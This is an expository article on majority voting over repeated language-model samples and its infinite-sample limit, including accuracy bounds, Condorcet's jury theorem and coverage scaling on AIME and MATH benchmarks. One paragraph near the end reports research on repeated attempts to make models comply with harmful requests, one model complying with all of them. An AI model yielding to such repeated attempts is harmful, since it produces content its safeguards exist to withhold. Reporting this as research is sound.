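# Majority voting over repeated samples, and what its infinite-sample limit says about reasoning benchmarks

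## Repeated sampling and the scores it produces

In majority voting over repeated samples, a language model writes several separate solutions to the same question. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and outputs the most common answer. The method requires more computation than a single sample, but no second model or further training. It suits questions with short, definite answers, such as competition mathematics problems.

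Voting also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because one model can have several quite different scores on the same test. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was right 74.4% of the time with one attempt per problem on AIME 2025, an American school competition with 30 problems. The paper estimates that a vote over unlimited attempts would be right on 90.0% of the problems.

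### Why the answers differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token after adjusting those probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they keep those values at T = 1 and move to 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches one. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same text on every run, apart from small hardware effects. At any temperature above zero, the runs diverge. Each token influences everything after it, so a different word early in a solution can lead to a different method and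 result.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting to the field in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. At the time, researchers got the best results on reasoning problems from chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead the model to write out its steps before the answer, and they usually decoded those steps greedily. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and took the most common final answer, a method they named self-consistency. With Google's PaLM-540B, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to the same answer, while faulty routes are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer. This need not hold on every question.

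Solutions rarely match word for word, so the vote has to be over final answers, which a program must first extract. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues' program took the first number after the phrase "The answer is". Komiyama and colleagues prompt the model to put its answer inside a box command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the program reads the contents of the box. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) represents this step mathematically as a function applied to each solution before counting.

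Answer extraction affects scores. If the program treats 1/2 and its LaTeX code as different answers, it splits the vote for a correct result. Komiyama and colleagues acknowledge that their program makes some such mistakes. They also discarded samples with no readable answer, which they note benefits some of the weaker models.

Many different solutions lead to the same final answer. Add up the probabilities of all the solutions that end in 84, say, and the sum is the probability that one sample gives 84. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) expresses this as a sum over reasoning paths r:

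$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} \pi(r, a \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, a is a final answer, and π is the probability that the model writes exactly that path and then that answer. The model's answer distribution on the question is the set of probabilities of every possible final answer. The most probable answer is called the modal answer, and the margin is the difference in probability between it and the second most probable answer. The distribution depends on the model, the prompt and settings such as temperature. Nobody can observe it directly, so Komiyama and colleagues estimated it from at least 80 samples for each pairing of a model with a problem.

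### Benchmarks with short answers

Majority voting requires samples that can give the same answer. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) states the condition as being able to sort the candidates into groups and get a meaningful count for each. Open-ended writing does not meet it, since ten essays on one topic make ten groups of one. Wang and colleagues described the same limit, though they thought voting could extend to free text if someone found a good measure of whether two texts agree. A benchmark also needs a gold answer, which its makers count as correct, and a mechanical way to compare it with the output. Only the grader uses the gold answer, so people can also use voting on questions whose answers they do not know.

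The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fits these conditions almost perfectly. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) describes it as an exam of 15 questions, each with an integer from 0 to 999 as its answer, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, have given model developers an annual set of 30 problems, although the MAA has announced that there will be no AIME II in 2027. With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so luck in sampling can visibly change a score. In one series of repeated runs in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a single model's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 60.0% to 80.0%. The running average was 71.8% after 64 runs.

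MATH-500 is larger than the AIME and consists of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced that dataset, which holds 12,500 problems from high school competitions, with answers that are unique once a program has put them into a standard form. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept the remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. The answers include fractions, complex numbers and vectors, so extraction errors matter more than on the AIME.

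GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts at PhD level. Each answer is a letter from A to D, so votes are trivial to count, but a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. With only three wrong letters to choose from, wrong samples can also agree with each other more easily than they could if the answer were one of a thousand integers.

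### The scores on one invented question

Suppose a model answers 84 to an AIME-style question with probability 0.45, 19 with probability 0.25, 210 with probability 0.20 and 7 with probability 0.10. The correct answer is 84. Five samples are 84, 19, 84, 210 and 7.

Single-sample accuracy is the expected share of questions a model answers correctly with one sample each. On this question it is 0.45, the probability of the gold answer. An evaluator with only the five samples would estimate it as 2/5, or 0.40. Published tables label this score pass@1, avg@k (the average over k samples) or Bo1. It is good practice to average over many samples, and the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) uses 64 per AIME problem. Single-sample accuracy differs from the accuracy of greedy decoding, the baseline Wang and colleagues used. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, their smallest model, UL2-20B, scored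 23.6% with greedy decoding and about 19.7% with a single sampled solution.

Random selection means generating N samples and picking one uniformly at random. With these five, the chance of picking a correct one is 2/5. Over many batches of five, the average chance approaches 0.45, the single-sample accuracy. Random selection is useless as a method, but it is a good control because it shows that extra samples don't improve accuracy without a better rule for choosing among them.

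Majority vote returns the most frequent of the N answers. Here 84 has two votes and every other answer has one, so the vote returns the correct answer and scores 1. Komiyama and colleagues break ties at random, so a batch of 84, 84, 19, 19 and 7 would have an expected score of one half. Majority vote is also called self-consistency, maj@N or cons@N.

Oracle selection is a hypothetical rule that returns a correct answer whenever at least one of the N samples is correct. It scores 1 here, and would still score 1 if 84 had appeared only once. A real system could use it only if it already had the gold answer. Its accuracy over a whole benchmark is called coverage, or pass@N.

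Best-of-infinity is the accuracy of majority voting as the number of samples, N, grows without limit. Each answer's share of the samples converges to its probability, so the vote returns the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give. This takes fewer samples when the modal answer leads by a wide margin. A question scores 1 if its modal answer is the gold answer, 0 if it is not, and one half if the gold answer ties exactly with one other for most likely. Over a benchmark, best-of-infinity is the share of questions whose modal answer is correct.

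The rules come apart if the samples stay the same and the gold answer is 19 instead.

| Score | Gold answer 84 | Gold answer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Random selection from the five samples | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Majority vote of the five samples | 1 | 0 |
| Oracle selection from the five samples | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-infinity | 1 | 0 |

In the right-hand column the vote throws away a correct answer that one sample in four would have supplied.

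Pass@1 measures how often a single sample is correct, and pass@N measures how often at least one of N samples is correct, so their similar labels can mislead. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) reports both scores on AIME 2025 for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with an average of 33.3% over four samples and a pass@4 of 46.7%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a pass@32 of 96.7% on AIME 2026, which corresponds to at least one correct sample in 32 on 29 of the 30 problems. That figure doesn't show how often a single sample is correct, or whether a majority vote would be.

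### What "majority", "best-of-N" and "best-of-infinity" mean

The winner of a majority vote need not have a majority. In the invented batch, 84 won with two votes out of five. The rule is strictly a plurality vote, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the winner as the output with the most votes. In a real example, problem 13 of AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer, 204, in only 17 (20%) of the 85 samples that Komiyama and colleagues kept. No other answer was more common, so the vote is right in the infinite-sample limit. Plurality and majority coincide only when there are two possible answers, and some of the theory treats this case.

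"Best-of-N" refers to different selection rules in different papers. Lightman and colleagues use it to mean scoring each of N solutions with a reward model, a second model trained to judge quality, and keeping the one with the highest score. *Provable Scaling Laws* discusses it with a perfect verifier instead of a reward model, which amounts to oracle selection. Komiyama and colleagues use it for selection by majority vote. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) reconciles these uses by treating the vote as best-of-N with a count as the scoring function, which is formally correct but hides a large difference. As *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains, best-of-N with a reliable judge benefits from any chance of a correct sample, whereas a vote over many samples succeeds only if the correct answer is the single most probable one.

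*Inference Scaling Laws* proved in 2024 that the majority vote converges to the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows. Komiyama and colleagues called the resulting accuracy best-of-infinity in a September 2025 preprint, later published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) instead calls the same quantity the infinite-vote endpoint, for questions with two possible answers.

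The name is a little unfortunate because it suggests the best score possible from unlimited samples, when it refers only to the limit of majority voting. On problem 30 of AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer, 240, in 14 of 85 samples, but its most common answer was 188. If those frequencies reflect the true distribution, majority voting will converge on 188 as samples are added, while a judge able to recognise a sound solution could still choose 240.

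A vote over a few samples can be more accurate than the infinite-sample limit. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs an example with two possible answers per question. Each sample is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions and with probability 0.4 on the other 30%. These probabilities give an accuracy of 75% for a single sample, 78.6% for a vote of three, and 78.9% for a vote of five. Accuracy declines from seven samples on, approaching 70% in the limit. Five samples are enough for nearly all the possible improvement on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the wrong answer is more probable, so a small vote is only sometimes right by chance, and this becomes rarer with each additional pair of samples.

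## What probability theory says about the vote

If a model answers the same question N times, with the same prompt and settings but fresh random numbers on each run, its answers are independent draws from a single distribution. Anyone who knew that distribution could calculate the accuracy of a vote of any size. Even without knowing it, we can say a good deal about how the vote behaves.

### Convergence on a single question

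By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability as N grows, so the most probable answer eventually takes the lead and keeps it. Accuracy on the question therefore tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is not. If the gold answer ties with others for first place and the program breaks ties at random, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* gives the limit as one divided by the number of tied answers.

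The margin controls the speed. Compare the modal answer with one rival, and score each sample +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The rival can draw level or win only if the scores add up to zero or less, while their expected total is at least Nγ, where γ is the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how unlikely it is for a sum of bounded independent terms to stray far from its expected value, puts the probability of such a shortfall at $e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$ or less. Adding this up over all the rivals gives the bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026):

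$$P(\text{vote} \neq \text{modal answer}) \le (A-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

Here A is the number of answers the model might give. The convergence proof in *Inference Scaling Laws* also compares the modal answer with one other answer at a time and then adds up the probabilities.

The invented question from the previous section has four possible answers, and the modal answer, 84, leads by a margin of 0.20. The bound guarantees that the vote returns 84 at least 95% of the time once N reaches 205. A normal approximation suggests that roughly 50 samples are enough in practice. The bound is loose because it allows for the least favourable variance and counts some failures more than once. It is useful because it shows that the error shrinks exponentially in N times the squared margin.

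By the same reasoning, when the modal answer is wrong, the probability that the vote is right falls exponentially towards zero as samples are added, at a rate set by the wrong answer's lead over the correct one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes plurality voting as a "mode amplifier" for this reason. Someone without the gold answer can't tell whether the modal answer is right, because the vote settles on one answer either way.

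### How many samples the vote needs

The modal answer's expected lead grows in proportion to N, while its random fluctuation grows only in proportion to √N. If the lead is safe once Nγ is about twice √N, then N has to be about 4/γ². *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Google's paper on its Minerva models, gives this figure for identifying the modal answer with 95% confidence. That means 100 samples at a margin of 0.2 and 10,000 at a margin of 0.02. The paper uses the estimate to explain why voting stops improving fairly early while pass@k keeps rising. Once N passes 4/γ² on most questions, more samples seldom change the winning answer, but they can still turn up a rare correct answer for the first time.

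A perfect checker needs fewer samples than the vote. In *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the vote with a rule that keeps the sample with the highest reward, where only the correct answer earns the highest reward. They assumed throughout that the modal answer is correct. They proved that, to succeed with probability 1 − δ, the vote needs at most 2 ln(1/δ)/γ² samples and the checker at most 2 ln(1/δ)/γ. They also proved that neither rate can improve by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. At a margin γ of 0.1, 95% reliability takes at most about 600 samples with the vote and 60 with the checker. The checker's bound follows because the correct answer has a probability of at least γ, so the chance that all N samples miss it is at most (1 − γ)^N.

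These are worst cases, and they come from different kinds of question. The number of samples the checker needs depends on the probability of the correct answer, which is at least as large as the margin. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the correct one with probability 0.51 and the wrong one with 0.49. The vote needs roughly 6,800 samples to be right 95% of the time, and the checker needs five. Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.02 and every wrong answer is so rare that it almost never appears twice. The margin is again about 0.02, but the correct answer usually wins the vote if it appears twice. The vote needs about 240 samples and the checker about 150. So a checker saves the most samples when two common answers are almost equally probable, and far fewer when the correct answer is rare but every wrong answer is much rarer.

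### Two possible answers

When a question has only two possible answers, every wrong sample supports the same rival. A vote over an odd number of samples is right when more than half of them are correct. If p is the probability that one sample is correct, the accuracy of the vote is

$$P_N(p)=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

At p = 0.6, a batch of five contains exactly three correct samples with probability 0.346, four with probability 0.259 and five with probability 0.078, so the majority vote is correct with probability 0.683. Accuracy is 0.600 with one sample, 0.846 with 25 and about 0.98 with 101. At p = 0.4 the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer are swapped, so accuracy is 0.400 with one sample, 0.317 with five, 0.154 with 25 and about 0.02 with 101.

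An even number of votes is no better than the odd number just below it. Removing one vote at random from an even batch leaves any leading side ahead, because its lead was at least two. It turns a tie into a win for either side with equal chance, as a coin toss would. This is why the theory usually works with odd N.

With two possible answers, the vote's accuracy in the infinite-sample limit jumps from 0 to 1 as p crosses one half, but at any practical N it rises gradually. *Odds Law* (2026) states that the vote's error is at most exp(−2N(p − ½)²) when p is above one half, and that its accuracy is at most the same expression when p is below. This is the general bound with A = 2, where the margin is 2p − 1. As N grows, accuracy approaches 1 on a question with p = 0.51 and 0 on one with p = 0.49, but a vote of 25 samples is right about 54% and 46% of the time, respectively.

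### A correct answer with 30% of the samples

With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote in the limit if it is more probable than each wrong answer. Suppose it has probability 0.30. The vote is wrong in the limit if a single wrong answer has the other 0.70, but right by a margin of 0.20 if seven wrong answers have 0.10 each. Single-sample accuracy is 0.30 in both cases.

Whether errors agree matters even in a vote of three samples, for which *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* gives formulas. At a single-sample accuracy of 0.40, the vote is right with probability 0.352 if all the errors agree, which is worse than one sample. That probability rises to 0.424, better than one sample, if the errors divide equally between two wrong answers. The improvement comes entirely from batches with one correct sample and two different wrong ones. These are three-way ties,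 and the correct answer wins a third of them, whereas it would lose them all two to one if the errors agreed.

Li and Li (2026) proved a general version of this in *From Discovery to Decision*. If two different wrong answers in any sequence of samples are counted as the same answer, the merged answer has at least as many votes as either had before, and the correct answer's count doesn't change. Merging can therefore never turn a loss for the correct answer into a win. In their example, each sample is correct with probability 0.3 and gives no usable answer with probability 0.1, and the correct answer loses all ties. A vote over 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time if all the wrong answers are the same, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 possibilities. Coverage and single-sample accuracy are the same in both cases.

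Some mistakes in answer extraction help the correct answer win the vote. If a program treats two spellings of the same wrong answer as different answers, it splits that answer's votes. The same mistake does harm when it splits the votes for the correct answer.

It also follows that a record of which samples were right and which were wrong is not enough to calculate voted accuracy. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) consider a question with 20 stored samples, eight of them correct. If nine of the 20 are drawn at random for a vote, the vote is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong samples all agree and 97.8% of the time when they all differ. They proved that these are the tightest possible bounds when the record holds only right and wrong marks. Knowing how many wrong answers are possible narrows the range, and knowing how many samples gave each answer removes the uncertainty.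 An evaluator who wants to study voting later therefore has to store the answers as well as the marks.

Errors can spread over only three wrong answers on a four-option test, far fewer than on the AIME. A correct letter with probability 0.30 can still win if the remaining 0.70 is split fairly evenly, for example into 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23. The margin is then only 0.06, so by the 1/γ² rule the vote needs about 11 times as many samples as it does at a margin of 0.20. If errors are split exactly evenly among the wrong options on a K-option test, the correct answer wins when its probability is above 1/K, which is 25% for four options.

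In practice, errors are often scattered enough for the correct answer to win the vote without a majority. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined 256 samples per MATH-500 problem from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The correct answer was the most common answer on 45% of the problems, but it had more than half the samples on only 20%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The two-answer calculation dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting between two alternatives, one of which is correct. He assumed that every member is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the members err independently. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable, and their reliability approaches certainty as they grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both conclusions controversial. Later theorems with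 different premises lead to rival conclusions, for instance that a small group can be best, or that even an enormous group remains fallible.

Repeated sampling meets some of Condorcet's assumptions better than a human jury can. Jurors differ in ability, but every sample comes from the same model with the same settings, so all samples have the same chance of answering a given question correctly. For a given question, the samples are also independent if the software generates each one afresh. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* lists ways this can fail, such as hidden reuse of state between calls, feedback from one call to the next, or correlated random numbers. Bay and Yearick tested the assumption on five separate sessions of the MATH-500 data. After allowing for sampling noise, they found that a problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions,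 which implied a correlation of about 0.0007 between samples of the same problem.

The assumption of two alternatives fails on most benchmarks, but this helps the vote when errors are scattered, because the correct answer can then win with less than half the votes. The more important problem is the assumption of competence. Nothing ensures that a model is right more than half the time on a given question, or even that the correct answer is its most common one.

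Samples from a language model are independent once the question is fixed, but the model may not be a competent juror on that question. A model that is right on 60% of samples across a benchmark may be competent on average, but its samples are then no longer independent, because two samples of the same easy question tend to be right together and two samples of the same hard question tend to be wrong together. In the MATH-500 data, this shared difficulty produces a correlation of about 0.40 between samples of one problem. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that independence and competence are in fundamental tension in jury theorems generally, and language models are an unusually clear example.

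### From one question to a whole benchmark

The voted accuracy on a benchmark is the average of the voted accuracies on its questions. As the number of samples goes to infinity, this average approaches best-of-infinity, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

As the example at the end of the previous section showed, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* includes another benchmark of two-answer questions, on which each sample is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%. Majority voting on this benchmark gives the following accuracies.

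| Samples in the vote | Questions with p = 0.8 | Questions with p = 0.3 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.6000 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.6240 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.6305 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.6304 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 0.6068 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.6000 |

Accuracy rises by three percentage points and then falls back to where it started. Condorcet's formula, applied to the average accuracy of 0.6, would give an accuracy of 0.846 at 25 votes and 1 in the limit. The jury theorem does hold within each group of questions when it is applied with that group's own p.

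An exact identity explains when the curve turns. On a two-answer question, the gain from adding two votes to an odd number N is

$$P_{N+2}(p)-P_N(p)=\binom{N}{\frac{N+1}{2}}\,[p(1-p)]^{\frac{N+1}{2}}\,(2p-1)$$

Two extra votes can change the result only if the leading answer was ahead by one. Either the correct answer was one behind and both new samples are correct, or it was one ahead and both are wrong. The factor 2p − 1 makes the change in accuracy positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. The power of p(1 − p) determines how quickly the change shrinks as votes are added. This product is largest at p = 0.5, so accuracy on questions with p near one half keeps changing long after it has settled on the others.

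In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for the easier questions and 0.21 for the harder ones. Going from one vote to three adds 5.8 points from the easier group and loses 3.4 from the harder group. From three to five, the gain is 2.8 points and the loss 2.1. From five to seven, both are about 1.5 points, with the loss larger by less than a hundredth of a point, and after that the losses exceed the gains. The gains shrink faster because p is 0.3 away from one half for the easier questions and only 0.2 away for the harder ones. If p had been farther from one half for the harder questions than for the easier ones, accuracy could have dipped and then recovered.

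Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had already used this mechanism to explain curves they measured with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They called a question easy if a vote over infinitely many calls would get it right, and difficult otherwise. One of their tests used 500 fact-checking claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, each with four possible verdicts. As they increased the calls per claim from 2 to 1,000, overall accuracy rose and then fell, because accuracy increased on the easy questions but decreased on the difficult ones. On one difficult claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so extra calls made the vote nearly certain to choose that wrong verdict.

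Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for the best number of calls in a two-group benchmark, up to rounding. For the example above it gives 5.96, while the exact optimum is five votes, with seven almost as good. Using the formula requires knowing each group's size and p, and in practice that requires a labelled set of similar questions.

### The shapes a voting curve can take

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* goes beyond two groups and classifies every curve that a benchmark of two-answer questions can produce. The voted accuracies of a question with p = 0.7 and a question with p = 0.3 add up to 1 at every N, so equal numbers of such questions always average one half and have no effect on how the curve moves. The curve's movement therefore depends only on the imbalance at each distance from one half, which is positive where questions above one half outweigh those the same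 distance below it. The paper calls the full record of these imbalances the signed voting signature. The signature and the whole curve determine each other.

If the imbalance is positive or zero at every distance, accuracy never falls, and each additional pair of votes adds no more than the one before. A model can meet this condition and still be systematically wrong on some questions, as long as enough others at the same distance are above one half. If the imbalance changes sign from one distance to another, the accuracy curve can change direction. The paper constructs a benchmark whose curve does so infinitely often, using groups of questions whose chance of a correct answer gets closer and closer to one half. Even so, the rises and falls in any curve total at most 50 percentage points.

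Five mixtures from the paper, all with a single-sample accuracy of 75%, make the practical lesson easier to see. The fourth is the example from the previous section.

| Make-up of the benchmark | One sample | Vote of five | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of questions at p = 1, 25% at p = 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% at p = 1, 33% at p = 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| 58% at p = 1, 21% at p = 0.6, 21% at p = 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.792 |
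| 70% at p = 0.9, 30% at p = 0.4 | 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.700 |
| 49% at p = 1, 51% at p = 0.51 | 0.750 | 0.754 | 1.000 |

The mixture that gains most from five votes ends up below its starting point. The one that eventually reaches 100% gains less than half a point from five votes and is still only at about 87% with 1,001. A short stretch of the curve can therefore be a poor guide to the rest. Real benchmarks rarely show such extreme behavior. Komiyama and colleagues describe voted accuracy as generally rising with N across datasets, with a few exceptions, but that is an observation about particular models and tests.

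### What a limited number of runs can establish

An evaluator runs each question J times and counts the correct runs. For two-answer questions, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* proves that these counts determine the benchmark's voted accuracy for every vote size N up to J, given enough questions. This is because any N of the J runs form a valid vote, so averaging the results over all the ways to choose them gives an unbiased estimate.

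The guarantee doesn't cover votes larger than J. For any J, there are two different populations of questions that produce exactly the same distribution of counts from J runs per question but have different accuracies in larger votes. Adding questions reduces sampling error but can't distinguish the two populations. Knowing the accuracy at finitely many vote sizes doesn't determine the infinite-sample limit either.

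Suppose an evaluator runs the model twice on every question in the mixture with p = 0.8 and p = 0.3. Both runs are correct on 42% of the questions, one is correct on 36%, and neither is correct on 22%. From these figures, the formulas in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* give the tightest possible ranges for the vote's accuracy. A vote of three must have an accuracy between 0.582 and 0.672, a range narrow enough to be useful, and the true value is 0.624. The range for the infinite-sample limit is much wider, from about 0.24 to 0.96.

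Two examples show the extremes. Suppose the model always answers 24% of the questions correctly and 4% incorrectly, and p is barely above one half for the other 72%. Two runs per question would give almost exactly the percentages above, and the limit would be 0.96. If p is instead barely below one half for that 72%, the results of two runs hardly change, but the limit drops to 0.24.

A claim about the limit therefore needs an assumption about how many questions are close to a tie. If no question has p within a distance d of one half, the accuracy of a vote of N samples differs from the limit by at most exp(−2Nd²). With d = 0.1, a vote of 301 samples is within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit. If p instead varies smoothly across one half, some questions are always close enough to a tie that the vote on them remains unsettled. The bound on the gap then shrinks only in proportion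 to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

The same problem arises for questions with many possible answers, because the two leading answers can be nearly tied. If each has a probability of about one half, the margin measured over 80 samples has a standard error of about 0.11, so a true margin of 0.05 could easily come out reversed. Treating the most frequent of 80 answers as the modal answer assumes that further samples would not change the winner. This assumption is safe when the margin is wide, but it is little better than a guess when the margin is very narrow.

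We can't derive the answer distributions from theory. Single-sample accuracy alone shows only that the limit is at least twice that accuracy minus one, because a model answers correctly at most half the time on a question where its most common answer is wrong. GPT-OSS-20B's single-sample accuracy of 74.4% on AIME 2025 is therefore compatible with any limit from about 49% to 100%. Komiyama and colleagues had to count the model's answers to each problem to put the limit at 90.0%.

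## The oracle upper bound and the gap below it

A vote can fail even when the correct answer is among the samples. Researchers measure the accuracy lost this way by comparing the vote with an oracle that picks a correct answer from the same samples whenever there is one. No rule that returns one of the N sampled answers can beat the oracle, because every such rule fails when all N samples are wrong.

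### Coverage as an average over questions

Suppose each sample on question i is correct with probability p_i. Oracle selection fails only if all N samples are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p_i)^N. Coverage is the average success probability over the Q questions of a benchmark:

$$\text{coverage}(N)=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

At N = 1, coverage is single-sample accuracy. Going from N samples to N + 1 increases it by the average of p_i(1 − p_i)^N, the probability that the new sample is the first correct one. That amount is never negative, so coverage can't fall, even when new samples outvote a correct answer.

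As N grows, (1 − p_i)^N shrinks to zero on every question where p_i is above zero, so coverage approaches the share of questions on which the model has any chance of success. This limit is much less informative than best-of-infinity, and coverage is meaningful only at a stated N. As Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys*, a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach 100% in the limit.

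Komiyama and colleagues published how many of GPT-OSS-20B's 85 samples were correct on each AIME 2025 problem. From those rates, the formula gives a coverage of 91.05% at N = 5. In a separate experiment, they applied oracle selection to actual batches of five and measured 91.04% ± 1.32 points. Four problems account for 96% of the shortfall from 100%. The model was right in 17 samples on problem 13, 14 on problem 30, three on problem 14 and none on problem 15, so the chance that all five samples miss is about 33%, 41%, 84% and 100%, respectively.

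The calculation has to be done separately for each question. Putting the overall accuracy of 74.4% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 99.9%, which is far too high. Bay and Yearick prove that this shortcut always overestimates coverage for N above one, unless all questions are equally difficult. Extra samples add little on questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right.

Observed rates also introduce a small error of their own. If an evaluator has five samples of a question and one is correct, the formula estimates coverage at N = 5 as 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, even though the only batch of five contains a correct answer. The standard estimator avoids this by counting batches. From n stored samples, c of them correct, it takes the share of all possible batches of N that contain at least one correct sample:

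$$\widehat{\text{coverage}}(N)=1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

The evaluator averages this over the questions. The result is an unbiased estimate for any N up to n, like the estimates of voted accuracy in the previous section. On the GPT-OSS-20B counts it gives 91.18%, compared with 91.05% from the plain formula.

No estimator can determine whether GPT-OSS-20B can ever solve problem 15, because a model with a true success rate of 3.5% would still miss 85 times in a row about 5% of the time. The limit of coverage on AIME 2025 is 29 out of 30 problems if the model can never produce the correct answer, 735, and all 30 if it occasionally does.

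### Why coverage climbs slowly

On a single question, the probability that every sample is wrong falls exponentially with the number of samples. If each sample has a 0.2 chance of being correct, that probability is 0.33 after five samples, 0.11 after ten and 0.01 after 20. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it falls much more slowly. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from several models and found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, often kept rising across that range. For Pythia-160M, a tiny model, coverage on MATH problems rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

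Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to how difficulty varies across questions. If a benchmark's success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^N is exactly 1/(N + 1), so the oracle misses 10% of questions with nine samples and 1% with 99. After N samples, the questions still unsolved are mostly those with success rates around 1/N or lower, and solving questions with rates ten times lower takes about ten times as many samples.

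More generally, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of missed questions falls in proportion to N^(−b), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, and also that, under mild conditions, a power law in this share implies a density of that form. When b is smaller, more of the benchmark's questions are very hard. Halving the missed share requires multiplying the number of samples by 2^(1/b), which is 2 when b = 1 and 16 when b = 1/4.

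They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' logs for 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate mostly followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget. It had no group of requests with very low success rates, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

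An AIME year has only 30 problems, too few for a smooth curve of this kind. At the observed rates, GPT-OSS-20B reaches about 95% coverage with 20 samples. Apart from problem 15, nearly all of the remaining possible gain comes from problem 14.

### Three different oracles

Besides oracle selection, researchers use the word "oracle" for two other procedures that need the gold answer.

Oracle stopping checks samples one at a time and stops at the first correct one, or at a fixed cap. With a cap of five, its accuracy equals coverage at N = 5, since both fail only when all five samples are wrong. But it uses fewer samples, with an average of (1 − (1 − p)^5)/p for a question with success rate p. Averaging this over GPT-OSS-20B's success rates on AIME 2025 gives 1.63 samples per question. Komiyama and colleagues report about 1.6 samples and an accuracy of at least 90%. No rule based on agreement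 could match this, because it would need at least two samples to detect agreement, and the oracle can stop after one.

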